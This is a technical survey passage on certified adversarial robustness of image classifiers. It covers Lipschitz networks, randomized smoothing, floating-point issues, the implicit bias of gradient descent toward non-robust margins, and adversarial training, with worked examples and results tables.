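These results, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, were better than those of earlier Lipschitz networks at nearly every radius. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier network trained on the same data, which had 86 million parameters. It was only 0.5 points higher than that of a version of the earlier network trained with extra generated images.

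### Certified radius maximization

Fazlyab and colleagues keep an ordinary architecture and include the certified radius in the training loss. They observe that raising the logit margin need not raise the input margin, because the scores may change rapidly near the boundary. For example, training could raise the logit margin from 2 to 10 while raising its Lipschitz constant from 4 to 40. The certified radius would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

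Certified radius maximization adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that is largest for correctly classified images with small certified radii. Training can reduce the penalty by increasing a lead or by lowering that lead's Lipschitz constant. The penalty uses a smooth version of the minimum over rival classes, so every rival contributes to it, not just the nearest.

An inflated estimate of the Lipschitz constants would force the network to be flatter than necessary. To get tighter estimates, Fazlyab and colleagues split each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU,

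$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{|z|}{2}$$

The linear part merges with the weight matrices on either side, where opposite effects can cancel, and the remainder has a slope of at most 1/2. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$, this gives

$$L \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|W_1W_0\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|$$

In the absolute-value network, the product $W_1W_0$ is zero, so the bound falls from 2 to the true value of 1. On a trained MNIST network, the full method reduced the average constant for a pair of classes from 266 to 64. With the layer-by-layer product, barely 1% of the test images had a certified radius of 1.58.

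| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 1.58, ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST at 1.58, certified radius maximization | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 at 36/255, ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 at 36/255, certified radius maximization | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the ordinary networks, this range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from the missing certificates. The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where it certified 18.0% of images at 36/255, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

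### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing converts a different margin into a distance and works with any classifier, even one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up wins $p_B$, the majority vote can't change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

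$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. It is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and votes of 90% and 10%, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 - (-1.28)) = 0.64$. Brau and colleagues credit the formula to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

They also show that it is another Lipschitz certificate. When the image moves slightly, the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't change much. For any original classifier, $\Psi^{-1}$ of each class's share has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. The gap between two classes' $\Psi^{-1}$ values can therefore fall by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the formula.

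For a two-class linear classifier, the formula is exact. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the winning share is $\Psi(d/\sigma)$, and substituting this into the formula gives $R = d$.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and smoothing does not move the original network's boundary. Smoothing can therefore use noise to prove robustness to worst-case changes, even though a network's own resistance to noise is poor evidence of its input margin. The certified radius depends on how the votes split, not directly on the original network's logit margins. If the network classifies every noisy copy with near certainty but the votes split evenly between two classes, the certified radius is zero.

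Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the certificate depends on sampling. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class. If we accept a 0.1% risk of error, the true share could still be as low as 99.3%, which limits the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ to 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the limit is only 1.91.

Hu and colleagues report that certifying an image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also object to the small chance of a false certificate in security-critical uses. More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also hides detail. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the typical change to a colour value is half its full range.

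Smoothing is also poorly suited to the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites results showing that it cannot give useful $\ell_\infty$ guarantees beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for inputs with $n$ values. In $\ell_2$, however, smoothing had clearly higher certified accuracy than deterministic methods as of 2023, according to *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023).

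### Are low accuracy and small radii unavoidable?

Certified networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones, and their certified radii are small. Adversarially trained networks also have higher accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured was about 80% accurate at a radius of 0.25, while LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.28 is 68.6%. This comparison is rough because the 80% figure is an upper bound from a small sample.

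The images are far enough apart to allow larger radii in $\ell_2$, as they are in $\ell_\infty$. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a certified radius of 2.29 is possible for these images. This is more than five times the largest CIFAR-10 radius reported for LipNeXt. But Huster and colleagues acknowledge that the function they construct to achieve the 2.29 radius would probably classify new images badly.

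More training data helps with both problems. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, its accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. But Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data.

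### Can a Lipschitz network represent the right boundary?

Some architectures can't provide good certificates even for simple tasks. Zhang and colleagues studied $\ell_\infty$ certificates for networks that apply their activation function to each value separately. Consider a classifier that should answer "yes" if at least one of $n$ on/off inputs is on. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible. But if a layer is 1-Lipschitz in this norm, the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most 1. If that total is split equally among the inputs, each weight is only $1/n$, so switching on one input barely changes the score when $n$ is large.

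Zhang and colleagues prove that adding layers can't solve this problem. For some sets of on/off inputs, no such network can certify a distance greater than $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, that limit is 0.00016. A network that can take the maximum of several values avoids the limit, because the maximum rises by 1 as soon as any input switches on. This helps explain why activations that sort their inputs work better, although networks that sort only pairs may need many layers.

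Leino identifies a different problem in $\ell_2$. Most networks are piecewise linear, so the points with a given logit margin form flat pieces that meet at corners, but the points at a given distance from a corner in the boundary form a curve. For example, $F(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and a boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. At $(0.4, 0.4)$ the certified radius is 0.4, but the true distance is 0.57. For the corresponding function in $n$ dimensions, the true distance can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the certified radius.

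A larger network can approximate the curve with many small flat pieces. In Leino's two-dimensional experiment, two hidden units were enough to draw an ideal boundary, but a network needed 200 to certify nearly all the points. Leino suggests using activation functions that produce curves directly.

This limitation comes from piecewise linearity and not from the Lipschitz certificate itself. Leino proves that Lipschitz functions can represent any decision boundary with exact certificates. Give the predicted class a score equal to the distance $d(x)$ to the boundary, and every other class a score of zero. The proof then has to show that no lead changes by more than the distance between two inputs $u$ and $v$:

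- If $u$ and $v$ have the same predicted class, a lead changes by at most $|d(u) - d(v)|$. This can't exceed $\|u-v\|_2$, because moving an input by some amount changes its distance to the boundary by at most that amount.
- If they have different predicted classes, a lead changes by at most $d(u) + d(v)$. The line between them crosses the boundary at some point $a$, so this sum is at most $\|u-a\|_2 + \|a-v\|_2 = \|u-v\|_2$.

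Every lead therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the certified radius is exactly $d(x)$. The theorem shows that exact certificates don't restrict the choice of boundary. But its construction uses $d(x)$, which is hard to compute, and the theorem gives no method for learning such a function from data.

### Do the guarantees survive rounding?

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that rounding can produce false certificates even with a certifier that itself makes no rounding errors. For three normally trained networks, however, the false certificates had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no certified test image with a differently classified image inside its radius.

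Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but subtracting such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another valid image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

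Murray solves this by computing an upper limit on the rounding error and requiring the logit margin to exceed that as well. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still took only milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

The computed Lipschitz constant can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues warn that a common method for computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a certified radius. Gram iteration avoids this error because it approaches the value from above.

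## Does training toward larger logit margins move the boundary away from the data?

Training toward larger logit margins does not always move the boundary away from the data. Ordinary training keeps raising the logit margins after the network has classified every training point correctly. In a linear classifier, this also pushes the decision boundary as far from the data as possible, but in a network with even one hidden layer, it can leave the boundary much closer to the data than necessary. This has been proven for some kinds of data.

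### What does gradient descent maximize?

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these settings rather than others. Cross-entropy creates such a bias because it never reaches zero. The loss on a correctly classified training point with logit margin $q$ is roughly $e^{-q}$, so a larger margin always reduces it further.

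As the logits grow, the points with the smallest margins account for a larger share of the total loss, so training concentrates on them. A point with a margin of 10 contributes about 7 times as much to the loss as a point with a margin of 12. If all the logits double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the first point contributes about 55 times as much as the second.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, made this precise for networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. With two classes, one can describe the network by a single output $f(x)$, whose sign is the prediction. The logit margin of a training point with label $y = \pm 1$ is then $y f(x)$. Since larger weights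 inflate this margin, Lyu and Li divide by the size of the weights to get the normalized margin:

$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough for every training point to be classified correctly, a slightly smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases. They also prove that the direction of $\theta$ approaches the KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) points of this problem:

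$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training point a margin of at least 1, which is equivalent to finding the largest margin at a fixed weight size. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, much as a point with zero gradient does for an unconstrained problem. Vardi (2022) warns in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. The theorem therefore shows a bias toward large normalized margins but doesn't guarantee the largest one. For ReLU networks, the theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

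In a linear classifier without a constant term, $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and $\bar\gamma$ equals the $\ell_2$ distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, so maximizing $\bar\gamma$ also maximizes that distance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) extends this to related training algorithms, each of which produces the linear classifier with the largest distance in a particular norm.

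In a deep network, the size of the weights only loosely limits how fast the output can change with the input. For a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, the layer-by-layer bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most $\|\theta\|_2^L$. So $\bar\gamma$ is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but because the bound is loose, $\bar\gamma$ can rise while the distance falls.

Lyu and Li found that longer training noticeably increased $\ell_2$ robustness on both training and test images, but Mickisch and colleagues found that distances to the boundary shrank over 40 passes through Fashion-MNIST. The length of training may explain the difference, since Lyu and Li trained some networks for 10,000 passes, with step sizes that grew as the loss fell.

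### Three networks with the same logit margins

A small example shows how a larger normalized margin can occur with a smaller input margin. Suppose each input has 100 values and the data form 100 tight clusters. The centre of cluster $j$ has 10 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The first 50 clusters are positive and the other 50 are negative. Any two centres are 14.1 apart, so no classifier can keep its boundary more than 7.07 from every centre.

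The following three ReLU networks all give every centre a logit margin of exactly 1:

- The threshold network has one unit per cluster, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_j/5 - 1)$.
- The no-threshold network also has one unit per cluster, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_j/10)$.
- The two-unit network has one unit per class, which adds up that class's 50 values, divides by 10 and applies ReLU.

Each network adds the outputs of its positive units and subtracts those of its negative units. In the table, the weights are split between the two layers to minimize $\|\theta\|_2^2$.

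| Network | $\|\theta\|_2^2$ | Normalized margin | Input margin ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 204 | 0.005 | 5 |
| No-threshold | 20 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Two-unit | 2.8 | 0.35 | 1 |

The two-unit network has about 70 times the normalized margin of the threshold network but only a fifth of its input margin.

Adding 0.2 to each of the last 50 values at the centre of cluster 1 raises each of the 50 negative units in the no-threshold network by only 0.02, but together these increases cancel the whole margin of 1. This change has length $0.2\sqrt{50} \approx 1.41$. The same change has no effect in the threshold network, because a unit stays off until its value passes 5.

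The thresholds protect the network, but each one is a bias term of −1, which adds to the size of the weights. An implicit bias toward small weights therefore discourages thresholds. Without them, small effects accumulate and cause the failure, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, but here the implicit bias favours the weights that allow this.

### The non-robustness theorems

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) use a version of the first two networks as an illustration, then prove a general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their $m$ training points lie in $d$ dimensions, have length $\sqrt{d}$, and are nearly at right angles to each other.

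They first show that a robust network exists. If no two training points have an inner product above $c\,d$ in absolute value, for some $c < 1$, then a network with one thresholded unit per point classifies them all correctly. Changing any of these predictions takes a perturbation longer than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt{d}$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible because the points are at most $2\sqrt{d}$ apart.

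They then prove that every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem is much less robust if the training set is small enough and neither class is too rare. Subtracting a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, from the positive points and adding it to the negative ones changes the prediction on every training point. If each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data, the length of $z$ is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. With exactly orthogonal points and $m$ proportional to $d$, this length stays constant as $d$ grows, while the robust network tolerates changes of order $\sqrt{d}$.

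The proof uses the form that the KKT conditions impose on each hidden unit. If unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$, then

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i$$

where $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if point $i$ switches the unit on and 0 if it doesn't (at the exact switching point it can take any value in between). Every unit is therefore a weighted sum of training points. Because the points are nearly orthogonal, subtracting $z$ from a positive point lowers the input to every unit with a positive outgoing weight, and raises the input to every unit with a negative one.

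Some negative units may be off at first, so raising their inputs might not change the output. But the KKT conditions also limit how far below zero those inputs can be. The first part of the change raises the inputs of all the negative units to at least zero, and the rest lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below.

The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training succeeds, and the same $z$ works for every network that satisfies the conditions. This matches observations that, in real networks, one perturbation can change the predictions for many images and adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

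The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only to small training sets. In 100 dimensions, it covers at most 33 exactly orthogonal points, so it doesn't cover the example with 100 clusters. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets by training networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest one. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ changed the predictions for all of these points, and the results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

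### From training points to new data

The theorem about orthogonal training points doesn't cover new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to test data drawn from $k$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal, all points in a cluster share a label, and the training set can be much larger than $d$.

With high probability, every KKT point then classifies almost all new examples correctly, however wide the network is. But perturbing the examples by a fixed vector, built from the cluster centres and of length order $\sqrt{d/k}$, changes almost all of those predictions. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster is just as accurate and tolerates perturbations of length up to $\sqrt{d}/8$. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training point would be accurate and tolerate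 perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

So a network can have this problem even when it is accurate on new data, although a robust network exists for the same data. The gap between $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $\sqrt{d}$ widens as the number of clusters $k$ grows, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it establishes little when there are few clusters. With 25 clusters, for example, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is $\sqrt{d}/5$, which is larger than the $\sqrt{d}/8$ guaranteed for the robust network.

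### Feature averaging

KKT points describe where training ends up if it continues forever. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead study gradient descent over a finite number of steps, on data with exactly orthogonal cluster centres. They prove that, from small starting weights, every hidden unit ends up pointing along the average of one class's cluster centres. The trained network therefore behaves like the two-unit network in the example. It is almost perfectly accurate on new data, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

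The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions. But in an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the units still learned averages.

More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that each unit aligns with a single cluster when training uses each point's cluster as its label. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that tolerates input changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. This robustness comes from the implicit bias of gradient descent as well as the labels, since some networks predict every cluster correctly and are still fragile.

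They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. On features from a pretrained network, units trained with two labels responded about equally to all five classes in their group, while units trained with ten labels responded mainly to one class. They also trained full ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits. The networks trained with ten labels were more accurate on the two-group task under PGD attack.

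This supports the idea that feature averaging is one cause of small input margins, but detailed labels are far from a complete fix. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured was trained on all ten labels, and its boundary was still very close to nearly every test image. Networks might still average features within each class, for example across different kinds of dog, but the ten-label experiment doesn't test this.

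### Changing the activation function

The bias toward averages also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace ReLU with a polynomial version called pReLU. For an input $x$ of length 1 and a unit with weights $w$, the output is

$$\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\,\cos(x, w)^{p-1}$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With $p = 1$ this is ordinary ReLU. With larger $p$, a unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

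This also changes what the units learn. Early in training, each training point that activates a unit pulls the unit's weights toward or away from itself, with a strength proportional to $\cos(x, w)^{p-1}$. Suppose a unit's weights have cosines of 0.8 and 0.4 with two cluster centres of the same class. With ReLU ($p = 1$), both centres pull equally and the unit moves toward their average. With $p = 3$, the closer centre pulls four times as hard, so the unit tends to align with it.

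If each unit aligns with a single centre, small contributions no longer add up to much. If we divide all the values in the 100-cluster example by 10, the centres have length 1, and the perturbation that made the no-threshold network misclassify adds 0.02 to each of 50 values. With $p = 3$, the negative units contribute $50 \times 0.02^3 = 0.0004$ in total, compared with a margin of 1.

For $K$ clusters with little noise, Min and Vidal prove that the averaging classifier fails at a radius of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ (0.1 for 100 clusters), while the classifier with one pReLU unit per cluster withstands changes of up to about $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$. In 2024 they conjectured that training reaches these two classifiers, and supported the conjecture with a partial proof and experiments on ten clusters. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson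 and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust pReLU classifiers for clustered data.

Min and Vidal also trained small networks on real data, to tell odd from even digits in MNIST and to sort photographs into ten artificial groups using features from a pretrained network. Robustness again increased with $p$, and accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly. But the MNIST units didn't learn individual digits, so the explanation for clustered data doesn't directly account for the improvement on MNIST. Min and Vidal suggest that pReLU keeps the hidden features more varied.

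### Does a simple boundary stay far from the data?

Gradient descent may also favour simple boundaries. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, drew straight lines between pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted the regions of constant prediction each line crossed. Larger learning rates and smaller batches produced fewer regions. Across training settings, the count correlated at 0.98 with the gap between training and test performance for each of three architectures. They also prove that a large learning rate leads to few regions in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

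However, a low region count doesn't imply a large input margin. In the 100-cluster example, the two-unit network has the fewest possible regions on every line between two centres: one if the centres share a class and two if they don't. Its boundary is only a distance of 1 from each centre, although 7.07 is possible. The lines between training points don't run in the direction in which the boundary is close.

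### How quickly does training reach a robust solution?

Even when the implicit bias leads to the most robust network, gradient descent may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed a ReLU network with two units and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

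$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}$$

where $w_1, w_2$ are the units' weights and $b_1, b_2$ their bias terms. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$. For almost all starting weights, the boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of $1/\ln t$.

If the numerator settles at 1, getting within 0.01 of the best position requires a denominator of 100, which takes roughly $10^{43}$ steps. In 10,000 simulated runs from standard random weights, about a quarter learned to classify both points, and the numerator settled at 1 or more in roughly a tenth of those.

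Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but in their example it affects only the last part of the distance. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the boundary is within about 0.1 of the best position after a million steps, so the input margin is already around 0.9. The slow rate would matter more if a larger network started much further from its robust solution, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

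### Acting on the logits directly

Besides studying what training does by default, researchers have added loss terms that act on the logits, hoping to make networks more robust.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the logits of two images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs a training image with an attacked copy of it. Clean logit pairing uses two unmodified training images chosen at random, so the penalty discourages large differences in logits across the whole dataset. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%.

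The improvement didn't hold up under stronger attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6% under the same limits on the attacker. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits, mostly made it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial examples that still existed. Adversarial logit pairing seemed to add some robustness, especially alongside adversarial training, but much less than first reported.

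Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, combines pressure for larger logit margins with pressure for stable predictions. The method, MaCS, minimizes

$$\text{cross-entropy} + 0.1\,\max\big(0,\, 1 - \phi(x)\big)^2 + 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The second term penalizes logit margins below 1. A network could satisfy it by scaling up its logits, without moving the boundary. The third term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the softmax probabilities for an image $x$ with those for a slightly noisy and blurred copy $\tilde{x}$. This discourages the network from becoming more sensitive as its margins grow. The motivation is the certificate that divides a logit margin by a Lipschitz constant.

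On CIFAR-100, MaCS raised the average logit margin from 2.31 to 3.64 and lowered a measure of sensitivity from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity roughly doubled. The average length of the logit vector grew by only about 5%, which suggests that the larger margins didn't come mainly from scaling up the logits. But Khazem gives the same two average margins for two different architectures, so it's unclear which network these numbers describe.

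MaCS also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, from 87.6% to 91.1% on unmodified images and from 39.9% to 43.5% on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

None of this shows that the boundary moved away from the images, because Khazem didn't test adversarial attacks. The sensitivity measure averages over random noise, so it is poor evidence about the worst direction. MaCS could therefore double the measured ratio without increasing the input margin.

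## How does adversarial training increase the distance to the boundary?

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging version an attack can find within a fixed radius, and trains the network to classify that version correctly. If the decision boundary lies inside the radius, enlarging the logits can't make the network classify that version correctly, so training has to move the boundary.

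### One training step

The objective has a maximization inside a minimization:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights and $L$ is the training loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is ordinary training on its results. Exact maximization is too expensive for a deep network, so most researchers follow Madry and colleagues (2017) and approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write one $\ell_\infty$ attack step as

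$$x_t = \text{Proj}\big(x_{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_{t-1}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj is the projection back into the allowed range.

Take the toy classifier with the gap $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$ and the class 1 point $(0.4, 0.45)$. Its logit margin is 1 and its $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is 1/7, or 0.143. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, a training step goes as follows:

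1. Both weights are positive, so lowering both values raises the loss. Two attack steps move the point to $(0.32, 0.37)$.
2. A third step would reach $(0.28, 0.33)$, which is too far away, so the projection returns $(0.30, 0.35)$. The logit margin there is 0.3.
3. Training computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at this attacked point and updates the three numbers in the gap. With a learning rate of 1, the gap becomes about $3.13x_1 + 4.15x_2 - 1.57$.

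The logit margin at the original point is now 1.54. Dividing it by the weights' $\ell_1$ norm of 7.28 gives a distance of 0.212, up from 0.143.

For a two-class linear classifier the worst case has an exact formula. A change of up to $\varepsilon$ in every value can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the loss on the attacked point is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(\phi(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

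Ordinary training rewards a larger $\phi(x)$. Adversarial training rewards a larger $\phi(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so it also penalizes a steep slope. Multiplying all the weights by ten helps only if this difference is already positive, meaning that the point is more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the difference for the original toy classifier is $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, and multiplying the weights by ten would make it $-4$. Deep networks have no such formula, but the MNIST measurements by Shafahi and colleagues are consistent with this pattern, since adversarial training reduced the slope far more than it reduced the logit margin.

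### What does a step at a fixed radius increase?

Ding and colleagues worked out how one such step changes the input margin of a single image. Let $m$ be the lowest logit margin within $\varepsilon$ of the image before the step, and suppose the step raises this minimum. Lowering the logit margin to $m$ then requires changing the image by more than $\varepsilon$. The effect on the distance to the boundary depends on whether $m$ is positive, zero or negative.

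| Radius and input margin before the step | Lowest logit margin within the radius | What the step increases |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon < d(x)$ | Positive | A lower bound on the input margin |
| $\varepsilon = d(x)$ | Zero | The input margin itself |
| $\varepsilon > d(x)$ | Negative | Only an upper bound on the input margin |

Suppose the radius is 8 brightness levels. An image 12 levels from the boundary will still be more than 8 levels away after the step, though its distance may fall to 10. The analysis gives no such guarantee for images already within 8 levels of the boundary, which most need to be moved farther from it. For an image 3 levels away, the step might raise the lowest logit margin within 8 levels from −5 to −4 while reducing the distance to the boundary from 3 levels to 2.

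It also assumes that the step lowers the image's worst-case loss. Real training steps use the average loss over a batch, so some images' losses can rise while the average falls.

The argument also holds approximately for cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues show that the gradient of cross-entropy points in the same direction as the gradient of a smoothed logit margin, which replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth maximum over all the rival logits. With ten classes, the smoothed margin is at most $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ below the true one.

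Their analysis suggests that a large radius should cause trouble early in training, when most images are close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, PGD training at 24/255 reached only 10.9% accuracy on unmodified images, about the same as guessing. When they raised the radius gradually from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data, accuracy was 58.4% on unmodified images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. This fits the theory, but there is another possible explanation. When a network is trained on very strong attacks from the start, giving the same output for every image may be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

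### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the objective into one term for accuracy and one for stability. In its usual form it minimizes

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the unmodified image. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the largest change in the softmax probabilities $p$ that an attack can cause within the radius. The second term compares the network's output on the image with its output nearby, without using the label, so it discourages a boundary inside the radius even around images that the network gets wrong.

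TRADES still uses the same attack radius for every image, whether the image is 1 level or 20 levels from the boundary.

### How can training increase a distance directly?

Adversarial training would not need a chosen radius if gradient descent could increase the input margin $d(x)$ directly. This is difficult because $d(x)$ has to be found by a search, and the nearest boundary point $\hat{x}$ moves whenever the weights change.

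The answer turns out to be simple. Before a small update $\Delta\theta$, the logit margin at $\hat{x}$ is zero. After it, the margin there is about $\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat{x})\cdot\Delta\theta$. If this is positive, the boundary has moved past $\hat{x}$, and an attacker has to go further. The margin falls by at most $\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat{x})\|_q$ per unit of extra distance, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

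Training can therefore increase the input margin by finding the nearest boundary point $\hat{x}$ and raising the logit margin there. Ding and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth networks and norms, where the gradient of the distance is proportional to the gradient of the loss at $\hat{x}$. For ReLU networks, they proved the weaker result that lowering the loss at $\hat{x}$ can still increase the distance. The formula above, from Xu and colleagues, also covers the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

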